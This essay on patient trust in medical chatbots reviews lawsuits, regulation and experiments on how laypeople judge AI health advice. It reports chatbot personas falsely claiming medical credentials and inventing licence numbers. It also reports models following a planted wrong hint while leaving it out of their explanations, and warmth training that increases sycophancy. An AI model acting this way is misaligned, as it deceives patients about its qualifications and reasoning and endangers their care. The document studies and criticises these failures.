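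So none of these philosophers gives a designer a good reason to include the sentence. A company can add it to any chatbot at no cost, so it is worthless as evidence even to someone who thinks software can have intentions. A defender could still say that the sentence comforts people, and patients may get some benefit from it without taking it literally.

The danger is that a patient who believes the chatbot cares may expect it to do what a caring person would. A caring nurse, for example, would notice that the patient had stopped writing and ring her. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented patient with metastatic cancer who talks to a chatbot every night. She tells it that she doesn't know whether going on is worth it, and calls it the only place where she can say everything. She keeps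 these thoughts from her oncologist, and they come out only when a psychiatrist assesses her. The chatbot may have helped her put them into words, but it may also have delayed her telling anyone responsible for her care.

A chatbot's use of "I" does little harm by itself, since it is hard to hold a conversation without the word. It misleads patients when it stands in for a responsible person. If a chatbot writes "I'll keep an eye on that", nobody has promised anything. By contrast, "The midwives at this clinic read these messages every morning" is a promise by particular people, and the patient can complain to them if they break it.

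### Accountability before trust

In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion by considering the politics of medicine rather than the nature of machines. Trusting a company leaves the patient dependent on its goodwill, and they think the public has little reason to expect it from the technology companies entering health care. Asking patients for trust under these conditions means asking them to accept that the companies may betray it and that perhaps nobody will be held to account.

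People who make this case would start with reliance, which they define as dependence based on a prediction of how the other party will behave. Laws, contracts and penalties make the behaviour of the companies behind the agent predictable by giving them a selfish reason to do what they should. Trust might develop later, if the companies deserve it.

Kerasidou and colleagues' main example is care.data, an English scheme from 2013 to reuse GP records for research and other purposes. People worried about their privacy and about companies profiting from the records, and the government eventually withdrew the scheme. Officials have often cited it since as a lesson in the importance of public trust, but Kerasidou and colleagues think the lesson is that nobody took the public's objections seriously. They don't expect voluntary codes of ethics to do better, because research suggests they barely change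 what technology workers do. They also cite legal scholars who found that English law at the time seemed to protect the makers of clinical AI while leaving doctors responsible for the AI's defects.

By Jones's standard, penalties alone can't make a company trustworthy, since a company that behaves well to avoid a fine is responding to the fine rather than to the patients who depend on it. Kerasidou and colleagues could agree, because they want reliability first. But Jones also gives a reason to expect more from the law. She thinks many people are "almost trustworthy", meaning they already see that others depend on them and let them down only when something else matters more. For example, an engineer may want a chatbot to send more patients to a nurse but lose the argument to a colleague who wants people to stay on the app. If the law required these referrals, she could act on the concern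 she already had for patients who depend on the chatbot.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) describes a contract that patients and clinicians might rely on, in which an AI system makes its users three promises, one about reliability, one about scope and equity, and one about shift and uncertainty. Software can't pay damages, so the contract is useful only if a hospital or company makes the promises on its behalf. Kelly expects health systems to support the promises with evidence and governance, which might include testing before release and oversight that loosens in stages.

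### A second opinion from a machine

An experiment led by Penn State researchers comes close to testing Hatherley's prediction that reliance on AI will reduce trust in doctors. Tutella (2026) reports in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* that 135 American adults had a short online therapy session about their daily stresses with "Dr. Alex", who concluded that cognitive behavioural therapy would suit them. He then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed with him.

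When CareBot agreed with the doctor's recommendation, people found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Disagreement increased perceived uncertainty most among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

This supports one part of Hatherley's argument, that AI can take over some of a doctor's authority. Dr. Alex recommended the same therapy in both cases, so people were judging him by whether the AI agreed with him. But the AI could raise trust in him as well as lower it, whereas Hatherley predicted a loss. Whether doctors lose trust overall would depend on how often the AI disagrees with them. For example, if each disagreement lowered trust four times as much as each agreement raised it, a doctor would lose trust overall only if the AI disagreed more than a fifth of the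 time.

The experiment also used a chatbot to play the doctor, Dr. Alex, because the researchers couldn't practically recruit enough human doctors to give everyone the same session. More than half of the participants thought he seemed human, and CareBot's opinion affected only those who saw him as more human-like. That would make sense if people hold a person responsible for a poor recommendation in a way that they don't hold a program. But people who find a chatbot human-like may differ from the others in other ways. A single session about everyday stress is also weak evidence about a 15-year relationship like Brendan's, which has had time to survive disagreements.

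Cheng Chen, the study's first author, suggests that a doctor could mention disagreement indirectly, by saying that one of her tools has highlighted some points worth exploring. This might protect the patient's trust in the doctor, but it also hides the AI's disagreement, which the patient might want to know about when the AI is right. S. Shyam Sundar has a better suggestion, which is for the doctor to point out the disagreement and explain a likely reason for it, such as training data from mostly white, Western patients when this patient is neither. The patient can then judge the reason, provided the doctor has good grounds for giving it.

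Chen also writes that patients in online medicine "may perceive AI as human or human as AI". Advice to trust only people is hard to follow if patients can't tell whether they are talking to one.

### The psychiatrist with the invalid licence

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose website, Character.AI, lets people create characters and talk to them. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how one of its investigators opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie. The character's description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April.

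The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked whether she could assess if medication would help, and she answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practised for seven years. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

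Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or claiming to be authorised to do so. The state doesn't have to show that anybody suffered harm or that Emilie's advice was bad. It asks the court to order the company to stop. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, no state regulator had previously sued a chatbot's developer for practising medicine without a licence.

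A medical licence is normally a good trust cue because it is hard to earn and a state board can take it away. A language model can generate a fake licence number with no effort. A law against false claims therefore protects the value of real licences, just as a law against forgery protects banknotes. Patients who check a doctor's licence are looking for evidence before they trust, as O'Neill recommends, but an invented number makes that check misleading.

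The case also shows how hard it can be to identify the people behind an agent. Dechert, another law firm, describes Emilie as a user's creation. That user chose her profession, while the company ran the model that wrote her answers and the site where people found her. Perhaps nobody intended her to claim a Pennsylvania licence. Still, the investigator asked a direct question about his own state and received a false answer, even if the company might argue that she was fiction on a role-playing site. Pennsylvania is suing the company, which is sensible if the aim is to prevent more such answers, since only the company can change what all the characters do.

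Emilie was not the only case. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tried ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots the following month. Characters on five of them gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter asked. On some sites the reporter had to create the doctor by writing a description, so a patient might not have come across one by accident.

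Anyone who advises patients to trust the people behind an agent has to allow for the possibility that those people will sell it. By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy proceedings. American bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a suit to stop unlawful conduct, but a bankrupt company may soon have a different owner. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. A buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use. It could also acquire private conversations about mental health from users who confided in a character because they trusted the company.

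An injured patient can also sue on his own behalf. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a Florida pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. He is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, which fits Hatherley's point about blame. Unlike Pennsylvania, he will probably have to prove that the advice caused the harm.

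### Rules on posing as a clinician

Pennsylvania relied on a law written for human impostors, but other legislatures have passed rules aimed at AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids developers and operators of AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The rule applies to both what the system writes and how the company advertises it.

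*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. A ban on AI therapy can go further than a ban on impersonation because it can also cover chatbots that openly present themselves as software. Lawmakers who ban AI therapy reserve the task for people, however good the software is.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Sidiropoulou and colleagues explain that the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. A later regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, but the postponements they describe don't cover the duty to disclose.

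Disclosure and impersonation rules make it easier for patients to place their trust in people, because they stop some chatbots from passing as people or claiming qualifications. But they don't improve the advice. A chatbot that introduces itself as software and claims no qualifications complies with both kinds of rule even if it tells a woman with a dangerous headache to take aspirin. Sidiropoulou and colleagues similarly say of the EU's disclosure duty that knowing the other party is artificial is necessary but doesn't show that the advice is valid, complete or suitable for the patient.

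European medical device law doesn't cover general chatbots, because it applies to software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. That intention doesn't change when a patient asks a chatbot whether to have a mastectomy. The chatbot can go from explaining a pathology report to recommending an operation within minutes, without any change in its legal status.

### Preparing patients or replacing clinicians

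Sidiropoulou and colleagues, specialists in cancer surgery, oncology, psychiatry and anaesthesia, propose a boundary that depends on what the agent does in a particular conversation. An agent may prepare a patient for care by explaining terms, helping her write questions or organising an account of her symptoms. It should not silently take over a function for which a clinician is accountable, such as deciding whether a treatment suits her or whether a symptom can wait.

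Two of their invented cases show the difference. In one, a woman has a temperature of 38.1 °C ten days after her first chemotherapy. A chatbot advises fluids, rest and something to bring down the fever, and tells her to seek help if she gets worse. That is ordinary advice for a fever, but chemotherapy can leave a patient unable to fight infection, and the chatbot never asks about her treatment. She arrives at hospital 18 hours later with dangerously low blood pressure and bacteria in her blood. In the other case, a woman becomes breathless four days after chemotherapy. The chatbot has her record when the breathlessness started, her temperature and her oxygen level, and directs her to the cancer unit's urgent phone line without suggesting a cause. She rings within the hour and a clinician sees her that night.

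The first woman's chatbot may have said nothing that was false in general terms. Sidiropoulou and colleagues call this a pathway error, in which an exchange leads to an unsafe action or delay. They distinguish it from a model error, which is a false or misleading answer. In another of their examples, a chatbot correctly tells a patient that mastectomy removes more of the breast, but then presents it as her best chance of survival. For suitable patients with early cancer, long-term trials found that mastectomy had no overall survival advantage over removing the tumour and giving radiotherapy. If the surgeon doesn't ask where her preference came from, the patient may consent to a larger operation for a benefit it doesn't offer.

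The boundary is blurred, because the chatbot also judged urgency when it sent the breathless woman to the urgent line. The cases differ in the direction of the advice. If an agent wrongly sends a patient to a clinician, it wastes some time and causes worry, but the clinician then corrects the mistake. If it wrongly reassures her, no clinician finds out until she is worse. As a practical rule, consumer chatbots may therefore lower a patient's threshold for seeking care but should not raise it. This rule would send some healthy people to hospital, and it would prevent chatbots from telling patients they can stay at home, which is one of the things patients most want from them.

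Responsibility also depends on who chose the agent. If a patient finds a chatbot herself, Sidiropoulou and colleagues think the clinic's duty is to ask about it and correct any harm. A clinician who recommends one has a stronger duty to understand the evidence for it, its limits and how it handles private data. A hospital that installs one should name a clinician who is accountable for it, keep auditable records and report incidents. It is therefore much clearer who "the people behind the agent" are when a hospital installs it than when a patient opens an app on her own.

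In that weaker case, the clinician often doesn't know that the patient used a chatbot. Sidiropoulou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 400 people with cancer and their caregivers, in which 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69% of those users had not told a doctor. They propose that clinicians routinely ask, without disapproval, "Have you asked an AI about this?" The clinician would then find out what the patient concluded and did, and which medical facts the chatbot lacked, before returning the decision to someone responsible for it. The proposal is sensible and takes little effort, but nobody has yet tested whether it prevents harm, and the cases behind it are composites, so they can't show how often such harm occurs.

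It also needs a clinician to do the asking. Sidiropoulou and colleagues recognise this by counting "returnability" among an agent's safety properties, which means that the patient can get back to a named person or service with the duty and the capacity to act. A patient with no doctor can still use a chatbot to prepare her questions, but she may have nobody to ask.

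## Can patients tell good advice from bad?

Whether it is safe to raise trust depends largely on whether patients can tell right advice from wrong. If they can, they will trust better agents more, and a friendlier voice will mostly lead them to follow more of an agent's right advice. If they can't, a bad chatbot can earn as much trust as a good one, so high trust is no evidence of quality. Designers who want to raise trust need patients to have this ability, while those who put trustworthiness first mostly assume that patients lack it. Calibrating trust to an agent's quality requires patients to have at least some of this ability, unless the designer separates right advice from wrong for them.

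Two studies tested whether members of the public can tell good advice from bad, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people trusted inaccurate AI answers almost as much as accurate ones. In the other, they trusted inaccurate advice far less than accurate advice.

### Readers who could hardly tell

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 questions from HealthTap, an online service where doctors answer patients' questions, and put them to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. Four physicians graded the AI answers, and the team classed 56% as accurate and the rest as inaccurate. The team then chose 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 doctors' answers for three experiments with about 100 people each. Each participant read ten random answers.

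In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than tossing a coin, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. But a patient who opens a chatbot already knows that a machine is answering. The second experiment, in which people judged the answers without knowing who wrote them, is closer to her problem:

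| Type of answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, from AI | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| Inaccurate, from AI | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| From a doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Accurate AI answers scored higher than inaccurate ones on all three measures, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Readers may have been slightly able to tell the two apart, but they were nearly as willing to follow the inaccurate advice.

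The doctors may have scored low because readers preferred clear writing. Doctors on HealthTap write quickly and for strangers. One misspelled "circulation" while explaining how to tape fingers, and another repeated most of the patient's question before answering it. Readers found the doctors' answers harder to understand. The result doesn't show that they would trust a chatbot over a doctor they were seeing in person.

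In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people the answers came from a doctor, AI, or a doctor with AI's help. Accurate AI answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness when people thought a doctor had written them, and 4.10 when they were told AI had. The doctor label had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate answers. That might be another, indirect sign that readers noticed something wrong with them.

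### Readers who mostly could

Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more hopeful result in *But it sounded confident*. They showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The exchanges covered five problems, each with two accurate answers and one inaccurate one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the advice was accurate and whether they would follow it.

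People trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice, by about two points. Across all the scenarios, they judged accurate answers to be accurate 75% of the time and inaccurate answers to be accurate 23% of the time. These rates happen to be close to those of Patient B in the earlier example, who followed 75% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Age, previous use of chatbots and confidence in understanding health information made no significant difference to trust.

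The average hides a wide range, though. Between 11% and 36% of people believed each of the inaccurate answers:

| Problem | Tone of the inaccurate answer | Judged it accurate | Would follow it (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 36% | 3.71 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 27% | 3.75 |
| Rash | Confident | 22% | 2.87 |
| Child with a high fever | Confident | 17% | 2.54 |
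| Heartburn | Confident | 11% | 2.44 |

The headache answer gave eye strain or dehydration as the probable cause and recommended rest and water, as a sensible friend might. The heartburn answer was to ignore the problem because heartburn is never dangerous, an absolute claim that a reader can doubt without medical training.

Denecke and Gabarron also tested whether a tentative tone would make people more careful. It hardly changed how confident the chatbot seemed. Accurate answers averaged about 5.4 out of 7 for confidence when worded confidently and 5.3 when worded tentatively, and inaccurate answers averaged 4.0 and 4.1. People apparently rated an answer as confident if they thought it was right, whatever its wording. The two tentative inaccurate answers were also the ones that most people believed. Tentative wording may make a wrong answer sound more reasonable, but these answers also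 concerned different problems from the confident ones, so the tone may not be the reason.

Disclaimers also had no consistent effect on whether people would seek a second opinion. Seven of the 15 answers included one, such as a statement that the chatbot was an AI and could not diagnose. Between 50% and 89% of people would seek a second opinion on answers with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% on answers without one. Nearly nine in ten wanted a second opinion on the inaccurate heartburn answer, which had a disclaimer, but about as many wanted one on the inaccurate rash answer, which had none. The lowest figure, 41%, was for inaccurate advice about a feverish child. Most people had recognised that advice as wrong, and some may have felt sure enough to reject it without asking anyone.

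The researchers acknowledge several limits of this design. They judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, without having a clinician check. They did not test every combination of accuracy, tone and disclaimer, so they can't separate the effects of the three. The disclaimers varied in wording and strength, and participants all saw the scenarios in the same order and reported what they would do about somebody else's symptoms.

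### Why the results differ

The two studies differ enough to change whether raising trust would help or harm patients. The agent from earlier sections is right 80% of the time, and its wrong advice does five times as much harm as its right advice does good. If people follow whatever they judge to be valid or accurate, then out of 100 pieces of advice, Shekar's readers would follow 76 right ones and about 17 wrong ones, for a net harm of 11. Denecke and Gabarron's would follow 60 right ones and about 5 wrong ones, for a net benefit of 37.

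Part of the explanation is probably how obvious the errors were. Many of GPT-3's answers were vague and cautious, so readers had little to object to. One person asked HealthTap whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained why. GPT-3 said it might help but there was no guarantee. Someone who knows nothing about the operation has no way to choose between these answers, whereas most adults know that a very high fever in a child can be serious.

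The definition of "inaccurate" also differed between the studies. Shekar's physicians could mark an answer "maybe" if it was debatable or depended on the patient's situation. If three of the four did so, the answer counted as inaccurate, even though it might contain nothing false and the fourth physician might think it entirely accurate. The physicians also knew they were grading AI. The team later had physicians grade AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "inaccurate" answers were therefore probably as good as the doctors' answers, and readers who trusted them may not have been mistaken.

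Grading medical answers is hard even for specialists. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience checked the same 70 chatbot answers about medicines. One found factual errors in 33% of them, another in 46% and the third in 56%. Denecke and Gabarron avoided some of this difficulty by using cruder errors, but these are also easier for the public to catch.

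The order of the answers may matter as much. Shekar's participants read answers to unrelated questions, while Denecke and Gabarron's read three answers about each problem. Judging by the scenario numbering, the inaccurate answer always came between the two accurate ones. Someone who has just read that chest pain could be a heart attack and needs an ambulance can more easily doubt a milder answer on the next page. Participants could also go back and change their earlier ratings. A patient at home usually gets one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Fewer participants were fooled by the inaccurate answers on the last two problems than by those on the first three, as one would expect if they were learning what to look for.

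Both studies probably overestimate how often patients would notice an error, because both told people to judge the answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether people notice AI errors while trying to get something done. They distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, and found that nearly every study measured reliance but few measured scepticism. They also cite evidence that people in a cooperative conversation rarely question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. A questionnaire that asks "Is this accurate?" after every answer gives them that prompt, which patients using a chatbot don't get.

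### What people do with the advice

A better test is whether people make better decisions after reading the advice. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 600 adults in Germany in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. Each participant read one real patient's description of symptoms and decided whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or treatment at home. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again.

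Ada raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT, the share hardly changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. People can evidently benefit from good advice, but even Ada's users don't seem to have been good at judging the advice they got. In an earlier test, Ada was right about 19 of the same 27 cases, or 70%, so its users would probably have done slightly better by always following it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a larger trial, also found that chatbots didn't improve people's decisions.

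Patients may be bad at telling good advice from bad because they have to check it against their own knowledge. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that laypeople judging on their own how urgently symptoms needed care were right 47% to 62% of the time on average, compared with 58% to 70% for language models. A patient's disagreement with a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is wrong.

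Medical training only partly protects people from bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong, but gave up their own answer 35% of the time when it was right and the model's was wrong. When wrong advice came with a supporting citation, the share of physicians who resisted it fell from 92% to 35%. The citations mostly made the advice more persuasive, whether it was right or wrong.

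Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that patients won't necessarily be more careful because their own health is at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with 812 people, access to wrong AI advice reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people more confident. Raising the stakes didn't significantly reduce the loss. A patient with a dangerous headache has far more at stake than the participants did, but fear doesn't give her the medical knowledge she needs to judge the advice.

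### When errors become rare

Chatbots have improved since GPT-3. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians graded 888 answers from four chatbots, including GPT-4o, and rated 5% to 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. OpenAI has since retired the model tested in the larger trial. It told The Star that many of its newer models make far fewer errors, including in potentially urgent situations (*Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, 2026).

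As errors become rarer, a patient's scepticism becomes less useful, even if she spots them just as well. Suppose she accepts 75% of right advice and 23% of wrong advice, roughly as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did. As in the earlier example, refusing right advice counts as a loss of 1 and following wrong advice as a loss of 5. The table compares her total losses over 100 pieces of advice with those of someone who follows everything.

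| Share of the agent's advice that is right | She uses her own judgement | She follows everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43 | 100 |
| 94% | 30 | 30 |
| 98% | 27 | 10 |

When the agent is right 80% of the time, the patient's judgement prevents more than half of the harm. When it is right 98% of the time, she refuses about 26 pieces of advice, of which 24 or 25 are right, so she would do better to follow all of it. This supports raising trust, but only if someone has measured the agent's accuracy. But if following wrong advice does 50 units of harm, as in the chest pain example, her judgement is worth using until the agent is right about 99.4% of the time.

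The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Developers tend to fix the crude ones first, so those left will look more like the headache answer than the heartburn answer, as the fever advice to the woman on chemotherapy did. A patient who has had 50 good answers in a row also has less reason to look closely at the next one. Shekar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with newer models and perhaps get worse. That is plausible, but neither their study nor Denecke and Gabarron's varied how often the chatbot was wrong, so neither can show whether errors are harder to notice simply because they are rare.

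*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this with newer models, but the study is small. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 30 medical questions from an internet forum. Five physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. Ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. This suggests that the public can't see differences in quality that doctors can. But the laypeople were mostly in their twenties, and the physicians hardly ever flagged an invented fact, so there were few gross errors for anyone to find.

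Reading the model's explanation may not help patients much either, because it can leave out why the model gave its answer. In another part of the study, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to medical exam questions, telling the model that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

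### An experiment that could settle it

To settle whether patients can tell good advice from bad, researchers would have to observe what people do with a current chatbot's advice without asking them to grade it. Participants would describe a health problem, say what they planned to do about it, read the chatbot's answer and then decide again. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) scores such results by how often people accept right and wrong advice, counting only cases where a person's first decision differed from the AI's. Otherwise, people who already agreed with the advice would seem to be following it.

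The researchers would collect errors that real chatbots have made, and clinicians who didn't know the source would grade how serious each error was and how easily a layperson could notice it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) shows how to present such errors. It planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers while people worked on ordinary tasks, and measured how much of it ended up in their finished work. Patients couldn't safely go home believing planted medical errors, so a clinician would have to correct every error before the session ended. Participants would have to work on someone else's case if the symptoms were dangerous.

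Participants would also have to see errors at different rates, such as one answer in five, one in 20 and one in 100. Some would get the same advice, with the same errors, from a doctor, to show whether people are worse at judging advice from AI or bad at judging medical advice in general. Studying the rarest errors would require a large sample. If 2,000 people each read ten answers and one in 100 was wrong, the researchers would have only 200 wrong answers, enough to estimate the share that people followed to within about six or seven percentage points.

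Finally, the researchers would give half of the participants a version of the chatbot that offers the same advice but is designed to win more trust. They could then look at the extra advice that people followed because of this design and calculate what share of it was right. Given the earlier figures for benefit and harm, the design would help patients only if that share was above 83.3%.

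## Do warmth and a human appearance raise trust without raising quality?

If patients can't reliably tell good advice from bad, they have to judge a chatbot partly by its manner and appearance. A designer can improve both without changing the advice, so the version patients trust most may give no better advice than a plainer one. If a warmer manner makes the advice less accurate, the most trusted version will give worse advice.

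### Why good manners pass for competence

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, a short theoretical paper by Aditya Gulati and Nuria Oliver, explains how a chatbot's manner could win trust. People who operate factory machinery learn how far to trust it through training, written procedures and experience. Chatbot users usually have only the conversation to go on, so they rely on mental shortcuts. Because of the halo effect, people who notice one good quality tend to assume others, so a polite and fluent chatbot seems accurate too. People also defer to anything that sounds knowledgeable, and human-like language leads them to credit the chatbot with understanding and good intentions.

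Judging quality by warmth works reasonably well with doctors, because a doctor who listens closely is more likely to catch a detail that matters. A chatbot can sound just as attentive without asking an important question, such as how quickly a headache came on.

Gulati and Oliver did not test their explanation. To do that, researchers have to change an agent's manner or appearance while keeping its medical content the same.

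### Adding a face and a kind word

Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, showed each of 80 students in Shenzhen 18 still pictures of a medical chatbot's screen and asked them to imagine consulting it. The agent appeared as a real woman's face, a cartoon woman or an abstract icon. On half of the screens it acknowledged the patient's feelings and offered reassurance, and on the other half it gave the same medical information neutrally.

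A more human appearance and empathic replies both raised trust. Partial eta squared, which compares an effect with the unexplained variation in the ratings, was 0.90 for appearance and 0.74 for empathic replies. Researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large. Empathy raised trust more when the agent looked more human, though this effect was much smaller (0.06). The students' intention to use the agent followed the same pattern.

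Much of the size of these effects probably comes from the study's design. Every student saw every version and could easily notice the differences, whereas a patient normally sees only one. But the direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, and since every version gave the same medical information, better advice can't explain the extra trust.

The students also wore eye-tracking glasses. After adjusting for the size of each area of the screen, Ouyang and colleagues found that students spent 13% less time looking at the conversation when the agent had a real face than when it had an icon. They trusted the agent with the real face most, even though they spent the least time looking at its words. When replies were empathic, students looked at the text 34% longer, perhaps just because there were more words to read. Ouyang and colleagues warn designers against maximising trust.

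An earlier experiment suggests how a human manner leads to trust. Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, showed 103 people videos of a fictional patient using a triage agent, which directs patients to a suitable doctor. The agents had three levels of human appearance and used either human-like or machine-like language. Human-like language raised social presence, the sense of being with somebody, from 4.41 to 5.41. Going from the least to the most human appearance raised it less, from 4.72 to 5.19.

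In the study's statistical model, people trusted an agent more if they felt more social presence (a coefficient of 0.27) and if they found it likeable or friendly without considering whether it was human (0.41). Consciously judging it to be human-like predicted trust only indirectly, through fewer worries about privacy. If the model is right, people can trust a chatbot as they would a person without believing it is one. Trust in turn predicted willingness to disclose information (0.68), but these links between questionnaire answers can't establish which came first.

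In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) studied a talking avatar that Dutch hospital staff can wheel to a patient's bed. It resembles Boston's virtual nurse, but a language model writes its answers using the hospital's brochures. In an online survey, 165 adults over 40 watched two short videos of it. Their trust averaged 3.9 out of 6 when they imagined having a hip replacement, and 4.3 when they imagined being the relative of a patient with delirium.

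The study had no faceless version for comparison, so these scores don't show that the avatar's face helped. The same people rated it only 1.9 for social presence and 1.5 for emotional intelligence. They trusted it moderately even though they had very little sense of being with another person, so social presence may help an agent win trust without being necessary for it.

Boumans and colleagues also asked people how much each feature of the display added to their trust. Showing the answer as text scored highest, at 4.4, followed by the hospital background (4.0), the use of the hospital's brochures (3.9), the logo (3.5) and the nurse's uniform (3.4). Only the brochures change what the avatar tells a patient, yet people rated them slightly below the hospital background. The uniform's low score fits with Robin's users being indifferent to her white coat, but people may not know what persuades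 them.

### When plain text wins more trust

Giving an agent a body can also lower trust. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people looked up health information with a text chat, an Amazon smart speaker and a talking robot that the team had built. All three got their answers from the language model GPT-4. People trusted the information from the text chat more than the information from the robot (p = 0.024). Trust in the speaker's information fell between the two, and its differences from them could have been due to chance.

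In interviews, participants said they were used to reading about health online, and that text let them go back, compare answers and work out what to ask next. One admitted that she could do "a million other things" while listening. People who found the robot easier to use also trusted its information more. The study had 16 participants and used a home-made robot, so it can't show that people trust robots less in general. A better robot might have done as well as the text chat.

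These results conflict less with the Shenzhen experiment than they seem to. Ouyang and colleagues added a face to a text chat and kept the text on screen, while the robot replaced text with speech. The Dutch avatar spoke but also displayed its words, and people rated the on-screen text as its best feature. A human appearance may therefore raise trust as long as patients can still read the answer.

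Another explanation, from Gulati and Oliver, is that people feel unobserved in a faceless chat and so are more willing to confide and to trust. They suspect that this is why many companies don't give their chatbots faces. But in Li and colleagues' model, people who felt more social presence worried less about privacy. Perhaps a face reassures people who are choosing a doctor but inhibits those with something embarrassing to say, though neither source tested that.

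A chatbot without a face can also earn more trust than a search engine. In *Trusting the Search* (2024), Sun, Ma and colleagues asked 21 people, mostly students, to answer health questions with Google and with ChatGPT. Participants rated their trust in the information at 4.05 out of 5 for ChatGPT and 3.77 for Google. They also trusted ChatGPT itself more, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55), but were no more inclined to use it for future health questions (3.52, against 3.57 for Google).

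People liked ChatGPT's clear structure and the ease of explaining a problem in their own words, and many were tired of commercial results on Google. Words like "maybe" lowered trust, but one participant distrusted answers that sounded too certain, since medicine is rarely so simple. Another had noticed that ChatGPT invented references that looked reliable. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were right, so it's unclear whether the extra trust in ChatGPT was deserved.

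### Models trained to sound warm

In the Shenzhen experiment, the researchers wrote the medical content in advance, so friendliness couldn't make the advice worse. The same was true of Boston's scripted virtual nurse. A language model writes the friendly wording and the advice together, so training that changes one may also change the other.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies and compared it with its original version.

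The warm models' error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 4.9 to 8.4 points on three tests of general facts, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60% in relative terms. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract must refer to particular models or conditions, since the averages on all four tests are lower.

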